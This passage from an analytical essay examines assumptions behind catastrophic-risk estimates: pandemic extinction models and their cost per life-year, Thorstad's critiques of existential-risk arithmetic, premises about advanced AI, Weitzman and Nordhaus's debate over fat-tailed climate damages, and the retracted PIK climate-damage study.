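The estimates that Fouchier and his critics exchanged stopped at a death toll. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, also estimated the chance that a pandemic would drive humanity extinct, and then what governments would pay per year of life saved by reducing that chance. Their cost estimates ranged from about 12 cents to $1,600. Both the extinction and cost estimates need assumptions, but those behind the cost estimates are easier to miss.

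No known disease could kill everyone. To do that, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat any drugs and vaccines developed against it. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that each of the necessary properties has been seen in some disease. Untreated rabies is almost always fatal, the 1918 influenza reached nearly every human community, and the Western Abenaki of north-eastern America lost 98% of their people to European diseases. Biotechnology might let somebody combine such properties in one pathogen. These examples make extinction by disease conceivable, but they don't show how likely it is.

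### Three models of extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the probability with three models, which they described as initial guesses. The survey model relies on an informal poll at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. The paper uses 0.05% and 2% as the ends of its range, but only the 2% concerns engineered pathogens, so the range does not represent uncertainty about a single risk.

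The laboratory model starts from Gryphon Scientific's estimate, which its own analysts distrusted, that accidents in American research have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of starting a global pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse. They then multiplied it by four, on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the relevant research and that laboratories elsewhere are about as safe:

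P(pandemic) = (0.002% to 0.1%) × 2 × 4 = 0.016% to 0.8% a year

P(existential catastrophe) = (0.016% to 0.8%) × 1/10,000 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

The one in 10,000 is the probability of an existential catastrophe given a global pandemic. The estimated risk is proportional to this probability, so using one in 100 instead would make the estimate a hundred times higher. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the figure "somewhat arbitrary" but also "excessively conservative". They meant it to cover scientists who intend harm, an outbreak after which civilisation never recovers, and other worst cases. It is a guess, and the history of the Abenaki does little to support it, since one people's losses cannot show how often a pandemic would do the same worldwide. The paper defines existential risk as total extinction, but the one in 10,000 also covers permanent collapse, and the later calculation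 treats both as the loss of every future life.

### Extending a curve to five billion deaths

The power-law model uses past attacks and wars. Under a power law, the chance that an event kills more than x people is

P(more than x deaths) = x^−α.

Earlier research estimated α at about 0.5 for terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, so an attack ten times as deadly is about three times as rare. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then (5 × 10⁹)^−0.5, or 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that there is one attack a year and that one in ten attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. For war, α is 0.41 and a new war begins every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars that kill over five billion people, and that a tenth of those would end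 in extinction, which gives a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

This assumes that the curve continues far beyond the data. The paper's example of a large attack, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 1,000 casualties, and five billion is five million times as many. Over that range, a small error in α changes the estimate greatly. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 divides it by nine. Because a tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack only three times rarer, most of the expected deaths come from the part of the curve that has no observations. Economists who study extreme warming have the same difficulty.

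The formula also gives a probability of 1 when x is 1, which implies that every attack kills at least one person. But of the 42 bioterrorism incidents the paper records between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. If only lethal incidents belong on the curve, the estimate for terrorism falls by a factor of 42, to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ a year. The curve may instead count the injured as well as the dead, but then an attack with five billion casualties would not necessarily kill five billion people.

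Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their models conservative because past attackers lacked the biotechnology that future ones may have. That is a good reason to think the estimate is too low. But the missing deaths are a reason to think it is too high, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

The laboratory and power-law models also give different chances that a catastrophe leads to extinction. The paper's loose threshold for a global catastrophe is 100 million deaths. On the terrorism curve, once an attack has killed that many people, the chance that it kills more than five billion is √(10⁸ / (5 × 10⁹)), or 14%. One in ten of those attacks leads to extinction in this model, so the chance of extinction is 1.4%, 140 times the laboratory model's one in 10,000. The laboratory model covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents, so this gap is not simply a difference between attacks and accidents,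 though attacks may well be more dangerous.

Forecasters have since disagreed about the same step. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses a tournament in which subject specialists debated long-term risks with superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions. The median specialist gave a 10.25% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and the median superforecaster gave 4%. Clancy estimated that the specialists' forecasts implied a yearly risk of death 20 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts did, and a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high. For the same expected number of deaths, the specialists therefore thought extinction about seven times as likely as the superforecasters did.

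### The cost of a year of life

Millett and Snyder-Beattie converted these probabilities into a cost with the formula

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R).

C is $250 billion, their estimate of what it would cost to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and maintain them for a century. N is the number of extinctions expected in that century. L is the number of life-years that an extinction would destroy. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and rounded the total to 10¹⁶. R is the share of the risk that the spending removes. The World Bank thought such measures would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed only 1% for extinction, because anyone who designed such a weapon would try to defeat medical defences. With the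 power-law model's higher figure,

$250 billion / (1.4 × 10⁻⁴ × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) ≈ $18.

Preventing attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people costs at least $250,000 per life-year by the same method.

C, N and R cover a single century, while L covers a million years. The formula therefore counts every later century as saved once humanity survives this one. It implicitly assumes that nothing else will cause extinction during those million years.

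### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad examines the opposite assumption in *High risk, low reward*, using a model that he takes from Toby Ord. Humanity faces the same risk of extinction r in every century, and every century it survives has the same value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected number of future centuries is

S = (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …

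Everything after the first term is (1 − r) times the whole series. So S = (1 − r) + (1 − r)S, which gives

S = (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect four more centuries. At 0.1% it can expect 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century becomes 1 − (1 − f)r, and those who survive can expect S more centuries after it. Since 1 + S = 1/r, the new total is [1 − (1 − f)r]/r, and the gain is

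[1 − (1 − f)r]/r − (1 − r)/r = f.

Halving this century's risk adds half a century to the expected length of the future, whether the risk was 20% or 0.1%. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk adds only one century.

The result changes if people cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of d, which can't be larger than r, adds d/r centuries. A cut of 0.1 percentage points therefore adds 0.005 centuries when r is 20% and one century when r is 0.1%. In this model, people who think that humanity is in great danger have less reason to value a given percentage-point reduction.

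The problem remains even if the future improves. If each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f/r, where r is the risk per century. A 10% cut is then worth half of the present century at a risk of 20%, and 50 times the present century at 0.2%. Assuming that people today can lower the risk in every future century doesn't help much either. At a risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut adds about 0.56 centuries. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to risks that vary and protection that fades.

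### Three objections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applied this reasoning to published estimates. The journal *Ethics* published a later version in 2024, titled *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

His first objection concerns cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a long period. Nick Bostrom had argued that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10⁸ lives. The multiplication is correct, but the cut must give humanity an extra one in 100 million chance of lasting the whole billion years. Even a total chance that small requires the risk to stay below about two in a million per century for ten million centuries. That is around 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many of the same writers expect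 this century. A tiny cut in cumulative risk may therefore require enormous cuts in the risk per century, including in future centuries that nobody alive today can control.

The second objection is that Millett and Snyder-Beattie left out background risk, meaning every danger other than the one that the spending reduces. Humanity may survive a pandemic this century and then die out in a nuclear war in the next. If the total risk is r per century, preventing one extinction gains an average of 1/r centuries. At a total risk of 20%, that is five centuries, where Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 10,000, so the cost per life-year is 2,000 times higher. At 1%, it is 100 times higher.

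| Model | Extinctions expected this century | Published cost per life-year | Cost if total risk stays at 20% a century | Cost if total risk stays at 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Laboratory | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $63,000 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $160,000 |
| Power law | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

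The last two columns use Thorstad's formula for spending that lowers the risk only in this century. Their values in the survey row differ from his because he copied the lower risk as 0.005 instead of 0.0005, which made his highest costs ten times too low. The final column also limits the biological risk to 1%, since it cannot exceed the total risk. Thorstad compares the results with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. Only the survey model at a total risk of 1% ever gives a lower cost.

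Thorstad also gives a less severe recalculation, in which the spending lowers biological risk by 1% in every future century. He attributes that assumption to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, but in their paper the $250 billion buys protection for only one century.

The third objection is about population. The Earth could perhaps support ten billion people for a million years, but demographers expect the population to peak this century at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women continue to have about 1.66 children each, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Thirty billion lives of 100 years each come to 3 × 10¹² life-years, about 3,300 times fewer than 10¹⁶.

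Multiplying that 3,300 by the 2,000 from background risk would be a mistake, because the two objections remove many of the same future lives. In the projection, most births happen within a few centuries, so later extinctions would prevent few of them. The projection also extends a trend of a few decades over many centuries, much as the casualty curve is extended to five billion deaths. Thorstad concedes that the projection could be wrong but doubts that the population would therefore grow to the limit of what the Earth could support.

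Thorstad gets a similar result when he assumes that humanity settles other stars. In a model by Christian Tarsney, people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending a million dollars on survival beats spending it on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. When Thorstad adds a thousand years for each colony to mature before it sends out settlers, the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

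### A time of perils

Most people who think the present risk is high do not expect it to stay high. They believe that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to control it. If they survive, the risk falls. *High risk, low reward* models this as N dangerous centuries with risk r, followed by a permanently lower risk s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then adds

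f[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (1 − s)/s centuries.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and never exceeds one century. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the expected length of the safe future. This table gives the centuries gained from a 10% cut when r is 20%.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
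| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The text of *High risk, low reward* gives a figure of 160 centuries for the case where risk falls to 0.1% after two dangerous centuries, but the paper's table and formula both give 16.

If the risk is high for two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, preventing extinction this century gains about 8,000 centuries on average, close to the 10,000 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted. Anyone who accepts both their cost estimates and a 20% risk this century therefore assumes something like a short time of perils, which the paper never argues for.

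*High risk, low reward* considers three reasons to expect the danger to pass and finds none of them sufficient. One is that humanity will grow wiser. Governments may become more patient and cooperate more, but if a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone, it would have only 20 times as many people to protect, and the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of 20.

Another reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In the model, risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. Clancy reports some support for the idea, since medicine takes a growing share of research spending and the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But spending on medicine mostly protects the people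 who pay for it, while preventing extinction also benefits foreigners and people not yet born, so countries have an incentive to leave it to others. The model also treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas engineered pandemics would come from new technology. Research meant to prevent them can create some of that technology, as the dispute over Fouchier's ferret experiments showed.

The third reason is that settlers on other planets would survive a disaster on Earth. They would be safe from asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions here, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 this century. A pathogen might reach Mars too, though the journey of several months would act as a quarantine unless the disease had a very long incubation period. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years, and the argument works only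 if the danger ends soon.

The tournament forecasts offer a rough test of whether pandemic risk will fall over time. The specialists' median chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity is 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. These medians imply that the risk falls sevenfold, from about 0.35% a year between 2030 and 2050 to 0.05% a year after that. The superforecasters' medians imply almost no fall, from 0.06% to 0.05% a year. The median forecaster at each date may be a different person, so these rates may not match anyone's view. Even the fall implied by the specialists' medians is much smaller than the drop from 20% to 0.1% a century that makes the time of perils so important.

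### Eighteen premises

*High risk, low reward* does not discuss the argument that advanced AI will remove the other dangers, which may now be the most common reason to expect safety. In *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Bernard (2023) lists 18 premises that this argument may need. "Aligned" AI here means AI that acts as people want it to.

| Claim | Premises |
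|---|---|
| Risk is high now | People can build AI that plans strategically; they have strong incentives to deploy it; aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI; some misaligned AI seeks power; some of it permanently disempowers humanity; other dangers are serious but do not cause extinction first |
| Risk will fall very low | Aligned AI can solve the other existential risks; it prevents misaligned AI; it stays aligned indefinitely; no bad actor ever controls it; no unknown danger remains |
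| The future will be large and good | Aligned AI produces a great deal of value; human lives are good; animal lives are not too bad; digital minds matter and do not fare too badly; humanity meets no aliens |
| Future lives matter enough | The value of the future is the sum of the value in it; future lives count for not much less than present ones |

If the 18 premises are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.5¹⁸, or 0.00038%. At 75% each, it is 0.56%. Bernard also gives a figure for 25%, which is a hundred times too high. He warns that the list is provisional, that some premises may be unnecessary, and that multiplying probabilities this way can be misleading.

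Assuming that the premises are independent matters as much here as it does for reactor pumps, but this time it makes the estimate too low. For example, an AI capable enough to prevent pandemics could probably also stop a misaligned rival. If the premises under each of the four claims were either all true or all false, and each claim had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that everything holds would be 0.5⁴, or 6%. That is 16,000 times higher than if all the premises were independent, though no single premise has become more likely. Someone whose concern is pandemics can also drop the first five premises, because surviving a pandemic is equally valuable whether or not AI is dangerous now.

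Defenders of the case for reducing existential risk can reply that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk would add about 16,000 centuries. Even if this scenario has only a 1% chance of being right, it adds 160 centuries to the expected gain, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays constant. Ord and colleagues reasoned similarly about collider safety. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a blog post from December 2025, takes this side, defending the view that the future could hold so many people, 10⁵² on one estimate, that even a slight reduction in extinction risk outweighs all other benefits.

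If the chance is instead 0.00038%, the figure from independent premises, the same scenario contributes only 0.06 centuries. The reply holds only if the chance of lasting safety is not too small, and the premises give no firm basis for choosing between 6% and 0.00038%. Bernard adds that anyone who relies on such chances must be comfortable basing decisions on improbable outcomes, which many people are not. Unlikely futures can also be terrible, so a reader who counts a 1% chance of a vast, happy civilisation should also count the chance of one that spreads factory farming to other planets or keeps conscious machines in misery. The expected value of survival depends on the balance between them.

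### Pandemics that leave survivors

Spending on prevention may be worthwhile even without counting on benefits to distant generations. Millett and Snyder-Beattie tested this by discounting future benefits at 5% a year, so that people born centuries from now count for almost nothing. The survey model then gives a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year saved, less than the roughly $100,000 that rich countries will pay in healthcare. The power-law model gives $190,000 to $500,000 and the laboratory model $330,000 to $16 million, so on those models basic healthcare is better value.

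But these figures count only the extinctions that the spending prevents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie sort biological threats into six classes by size and give costs for four of them. The two classes they leave out fall between disasters that kill up to 100,000 people and human extinction, and include pandemics that kill millions.

Their own assumptions are enough to fill part of the gap. The laboratory model implies 0.016 to 0.8 pandemics a century. Gryphon's figures for escaped influenza suggest 4 million to 80 million deaths in each, and the World Bank's 20% reduction applies. Counting 50 life-years for each death, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie do, the best case costs

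$250 billion / (0.8 × 80 million × 50 × 0.2) ≈ $390 per life-year,

and the worst costs about $390,000. With a constant total risk of 20% a century, the laboratory model's cost for preventing extinction alone is $63,000 to $3.1 million. On those assumptions, preventing ordinary pandemics accounts for at least eight times as much of the benefit as preventing extinction.

If the worst pandemics killed a billion people, as Lipsitch and Inglesby thought possible, the best-case cost would fall to $31 per life-year. That equals the lowest cost Millett and Snyder-Beattie obtained from the laboratory model by counting a million years of future lives. The $31 figure still depends on Gryphon's highest accident rate and on health systems working as well against an engineered virus as against a natural one, but researchers can investigate both assumptions now.

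## Climate change and the assumptions about extreme warming

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended one curve far beyond their data, from small attacks to five billion deaths. Economists who estimate the cost of extreme warming have to extend two, one for the probability of each amount of warming and one for the harm it would do. There is some evidence for both at two or three degrees and almost none at ten. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in 2009 that the far ends of these curves could outweigh everything else in the calculation. William Nordhaus of Yale, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied that this happens only under special conditions.

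### From carbon dioxide to lost output

Climate sensitivity is the rise in the Earth's average surface temperature that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) thought it likely to be between 2°C and 4.5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Every doubling adds roughly the same warming, so

eventual warming = S × log₂(concentration / 280),

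where S is the sensitivity and 280 parts per million is the concentration before industry. At 700 parts per million, a sensitivity of 3°C leads to about 4°C of warming, and a sensitivity of 4.5°C leads to about 6°C.

High values of S are hard to rule out because of feedbacks, in which warming causes changes that add to the warming. Without any feedback S would be about 1.2°C. If g is the strength of the feedbacks, then

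S = 1.2 / (1 − g).

A feedback factor (g) of 0.6 gives a climate sensitivity of 3°C. If the true g is 0.4, the sensitivity is 2°C, but if it is 0.8, the sensitivity is 6°C. An error of 0.2 in g could therefore mean that the true sensitivity is 1°C lower or 3°C higher than estimated.

A damage function turns warming into lost output. In the 2008 version of DICE, Nordhaus's model, the share of output lost at a warming of T degrees is

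aT² / (1 + aT²), with a = 0.002388.

At 3°C, aT² is 0.0215 and the loss is 2.1%. The loss is 7.9% at 6°C and 25.6% at 12°C. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) describes the studies behind such functions as extremely crude. They mostly cover rich countries and warming of up to 2.5°C, so the 3°C figure is already slightly beyond most of the evidence. The figures for 6°C and 12°C come from the shape of the formula.

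The quadratic shape has little justification. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, wrote that economists used it mainly because they knew it from other models, and that almost any function can fit the assumed losses at low temperatures. He preferred an exponential, in which the loss is 1 − exp(−aT²). The table compares both with an invented third curve, which replaces aT² in the DICE formula with aT² + 0.914(T/6)⁷.

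| Warming | DICE | Exponential | Invented steep curve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.8% | Studies of slightly lower warming, mostly in rich countries |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 8.2% | 50% | Few studies |
| 12°C | 25.6% | 29.1% | 99% | No comparable human experience |

With the same value of a, Weitzman's exponential makes little difference even at 12°C. The steep curve makes a very large difference, but at 3°C it is only 0.7 percentage points above DICE, a gap too small for crude studies to detect.

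The limits of human heat tolerance are one reason to doubt the DICE value at 12°C. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) cites a calculation by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber for warming of 11°C to 12°C. More than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill a person in about six hours, even one resting naked in the shade, soaked with water and in a strong wind. Such a world would probably lose more than a quarter of its output. But Weitzman adds that the DICE formula was never meant for such temperatures.

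Economic growth makes the modelled loss look smaller still. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 55 times its present size in two centuries. DICE's 19% loss at 10°C would still leave it 44 times its present size, as if growth had been 1.9% a year. The formula also multiplies output by a fraction, which implies that extra wealth can readily make up for extra heat. That is reasonable if warming mostly means more expensive food and more air conditioning, but less so if it destroys health or species that money cannot replace. When economists subtract the harm from welfare instead, the model's optimal emissions cuts are much deeper, even with no uncertainty about temperature. Stern complained in *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change* that the models' assumptions "come close to assuming directly that the impacts and costs will be modest".

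### Two curves through the same points

A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of extreme values falls at least as fast as an exponential, as in the normal distribution (the bell curve). It has a heavy or fat tail if the probability falls more slowly, as in a power law. Weitzman fitted a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution to the same two points, a 50% chance that climate sensitivity is above 3°C and a 15% chance that it is above 4.5°C.

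| Sensitivity above | Heavy tail (power law) | Thin tail (normal) | Heavy divided by thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% | 3 |
| 8°C | 2.7% | 0.03% | 100 |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% | 20,000 |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% | about 30 million |

Weitzman's table gives the thin-tailed probability at 8°C as 0.3%, but his two calibration points imply 0.03%, so the table seems to be missing a zero after the decimal point.

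The heavy tail gives a higher probability than the thin tail for the most extreme warming, but not for every level of warming. If greenhouse gases level off at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the chance of at least 5°C of warming is 25% with the heavy tail and 29% with the thin tail. The chance of at least 10°C is 3.2% with the heavy tail and 0.1% with the thin tail. According to Weitzman, the policies that standard economic analyses recommend typically let carbon dioxide alone rise to nearly 700 parts per million.

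A heavy tail alone need not make extreme warming economically important. Suppose every sensitivity above 10°C produces exactly 10°C of warming. The heavy tail gives this a 1.4% chance, and DICE puts the resulting loss at 19% of output. The average loss is then about 0.3% of output, much less than the 2.1% loss at 3°C. With the steep damage function, the loss at 10°C is 97% and the average rises to 1.4%. With the thin tail, the average is below 0.0001% under either damage function. An analyst can therefore make extreme warming seem unimportant by choosing either a thin tail or a mild damage function.

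### The dismal theorem

Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper that uncertainty about the spread of a distribution produces a heavy tail by itself, and that the expected loss can then have no upper limit. He called this the dismal theorem.

Let C be consumption per person about two centuries from now, as a multiple of today's level, and let y = ln C. Economists usually assume that a given loss hurts poor people more than rich people. In one standard version, utility (their measure of welfare) is −1/C. A fall in consumption from 1 to 1/2 then lowers utility by 1, while a fall from 1/10 to 1/20 lowers it by 10. Because C = eʸ, utility also equals −e⁻ʸ.

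Suppose first that y follows a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation s are known. Then

expected utility = −exp(−μ + s²/2),

which is a finite number. Terrible outcomes are possible, but their probability shrinks faster than the harm grows.

In practice, researchers have to estimate s from n observations. Both small and large values of s may be compatible with the data, so researchers average the normal curves for every possible s, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Weitzman gives each s a starting weight proportional to s⁻ᵏ, where k measures how strongly prior knowledge counts against large values. The average is a Student's t-distribution, which looks much like a normal curve in the middle but has heavy tails, with density proportional to |y|⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾ far from the centre.

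The contribution of a very bad outcome to the expected loss is its harm multiplied by its probability, which is proportional to

e^|y| / |y|ⁿ⁺ᵏ.

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the contributions grow without limit as y falls and their total is infinite. More data raise n and make each extreme outcome less likely, but the total remains infinite for any finite amount of data. Weitzman states the theorem for the value of an extra unit of future consumption. With this utility function, that value is 1/C², which grows even faster as C falls.

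In the application to climate, s stands for an uncertain multiplier resembling climate sensitivity, and each scientific study counts as something like one observation. Weitzman acknowledges that this analogy is loose. The infinity also comes from very extreme values of y. If n + k is 10, the contributions shrink as y falls to −10 and grow only after that. At y = −10, a person who now spends $22,000 a year would have about one dollar a year.

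Weitzman therefore puts a floor under consumption, below which everyone dies. He derives it from λ, the rate at which people give up consumption to lower their risk of death. For one person, studies suggest that λ is around 100 times yearly consumption. For civilisation as a whole Weitzman supposes it is much higher, perhaps 1,000. If q is the probability of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, the share of consumption that people would give up to avoid it is

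qλ / (1 + qλ).

At a q of 0.5%, this is 83% with a λ of 1,000 and 33% with a λ of 100, before discounting for the distant date. The floor makes the answer finite, but it now depends on the value of civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009) concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. His later draft shows that a society with such a utility function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^−1,000,000. Real societies, by contrast, accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinous.

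The tail must also be heavy enough. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^θ, so a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite if relative risk aversion is below θ. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly an extra unit gains value as people get poorer, and it is 2 for the utility function −1/C.

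To estimate θ, Nordhaus examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. All falls above about 15% gave a θ of 4.2, while the most extreme gave 2.3 to 2.4. Taking 3 as a typical value, he concluded that the theorem holds only if risk aversion is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. He seems to have used the wrong exponent. The one he estimated describes the cumulative probability, but his formula needs the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower. The minimum risk aversion should therefore be 3, and for the worst collapses it is about 2.3, only slightly above the value of 2 that Weitzman uses.

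The national record may also be a poor guide to a global collapse. Countries that collapsed could still trade with others and receive aid, but they could not if every country collapsed together. Nordhaus chose the record because he found it hard to see how climate damage could match the economic stress of the Second World War or a long civil war. His view is plausible for moderate warming, but applying it to 10°C assumes much of what the two economists disagreed about.

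Nordhaus also tried to put an upper limit on climate sensitivity. In Antarctic ice cores covering 400,000 years, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so a simple fit between the two should exaggerate the sensitivity. The fit gave about 11°C, and Nordhaus proposed cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. This removes the infinity if the rest of the model is bounded too. But Weitzman had already answered that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the harm, because nobody knows the damage function at such temperatures, and the loss at 12°C might be 26% or 99%.

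The two also disagreed about how to combine evidence. Weitzman averaged the upper 5% points of 22 studies of climate sensitivity and got about 7°C. He then added an allowance for greenhouse gases released by thawing soils, and reached a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus objected that the allowance had little evidence behind it, and that averaging the extremes of separate studies ignores what they show together. If one study has ten observations and another has 10,000, the average of their margins of error is far too wide, because the second study is much more precise. Weitzman's method would be right only if all the studies used exactly the same data. But treating the studies as independent would make the tail too thin if several of them relied on the same records. The true tail probably lies between these two estimates.

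Nordhaus's last objection is that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect a choice between policies, however much they lower expected welfare. He uses the term "strong tail dominance" for cases in which the best policy keeps changing as the analyst considers ever rarer events. Under "weak tail dominance", the best policy eventually stops changing, but rare events still matter a great deal. Nordhaus found no good evidence that climate change is a case of strong tail dominance. Weitzman later called the infinity a side show and said his real concern was how much the answer depends on arbitrary choices about the tail, which is still a problem if tail dominance is only weak.

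### A narrower range

Research since then has narrowed the estimated range of climate sensitivity. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined evidence from feedback processes, the historical record and past climates. It mostly raised the lower end of the range, because all three lines of evidence were hard to reconcile with values below 2°C. Past climates gave the strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C. The narrower range depends partly on the researchers' judgement that the three lines are largely independent.

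An article republished by Skeptical Science gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2.6°C to 4.1°C, with a 6% to 18% chance that it is above 4.5°C, almost the same as the 5% to 17% that Weitzman had taken from the IPCC's 2007 wording. Refitting his two curves to a median of 3°C and a 17% chance of more than 4.1°C gives a 0.8% chance of more than 10°C with the heavy tail, down from 1.4%, and about one in 1.6 billion with the thin tail, down from one in 1.4 million. The absolute gap between them, which matters more for expected losses, has shrunk by around 40%. But the heavy-tailed probability is now 12 million times the thin-tailed one, so knowing the middle of the range better has not shown which curve to use.

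According to IntelliNews, the scenarios that climate modellers published in April 2026 drop the old high-emission pathways as implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower. Keywan Riahi, who led a 2011 study of the worst-case pathway, said the pathway "was never a likely case" but a plausible upper bound (Deseret News, 2026). Lower concentrations reduce the danger whichever tail is right. On Weitzman's original heavy tail, stabilising at 500 parts per million instead of 700 cuts the chance of 10°C of warming from 3.2% to 0.8%.

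### One country's data

Some economists use past weather to estimate climate damages instead of assuming a formula. In *The economic commitment of climate change* (*Nature*, 2024), Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) measured how changes in temperature and rainfall had affected economic growth and projected the effects to mid-century. They used data from regions within countries, which show local weather better than national averages do.

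*Nature* published two critiques of the paper in August 2025. One found that data from a single country, Uzbekistan, accounted for much of the result. In a hypothetical case where 50 regions each lose 1% of output per degree and the records of one more show a loss of 52%, the average loss is 2%. If those records are wrong and that region also loses 1%, the average should be 1%. The paper in effect assumed that economic records from every country were reliable enough to use together.

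Another issue was spatial correlation, the tendency of neighbouring regions to have similar weather and economic shocks. Regional data provide many more observations than national data, but the observations are not all independent. If 100 regions contain only as much information as 25 independent ones, the true margin of error is twice as wide as the one calculated by treating all 100 as independent.

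The researchers published a revised analysis that month. In a statement that December, PIK (2025) said the researchers broadly agreed with the critics and had corrected both the data and the method. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains that *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, so the researchers retracted the paper and planned to submit a new version for review. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that *Nature* had already corrected the paper in July 2024 because some rows of data appeared as decimals instead of percentage points.

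The authors maintain that climate change does substantial economic harm, that the harm outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy, and that other research supports both conclusions. The retraction doesn't refute those claims, but the paper can no longer serve as evidence for them. The paper concerned warming by mid-century, for which economists have far more data than for 6°C or 12°C of warming, yet one country's records could still change the result substantially.

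### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC has to describe both well-studied and poorly studied dangers, and it uses two scales to do so. The likelihood scale attaches a range of probabilities to each term:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
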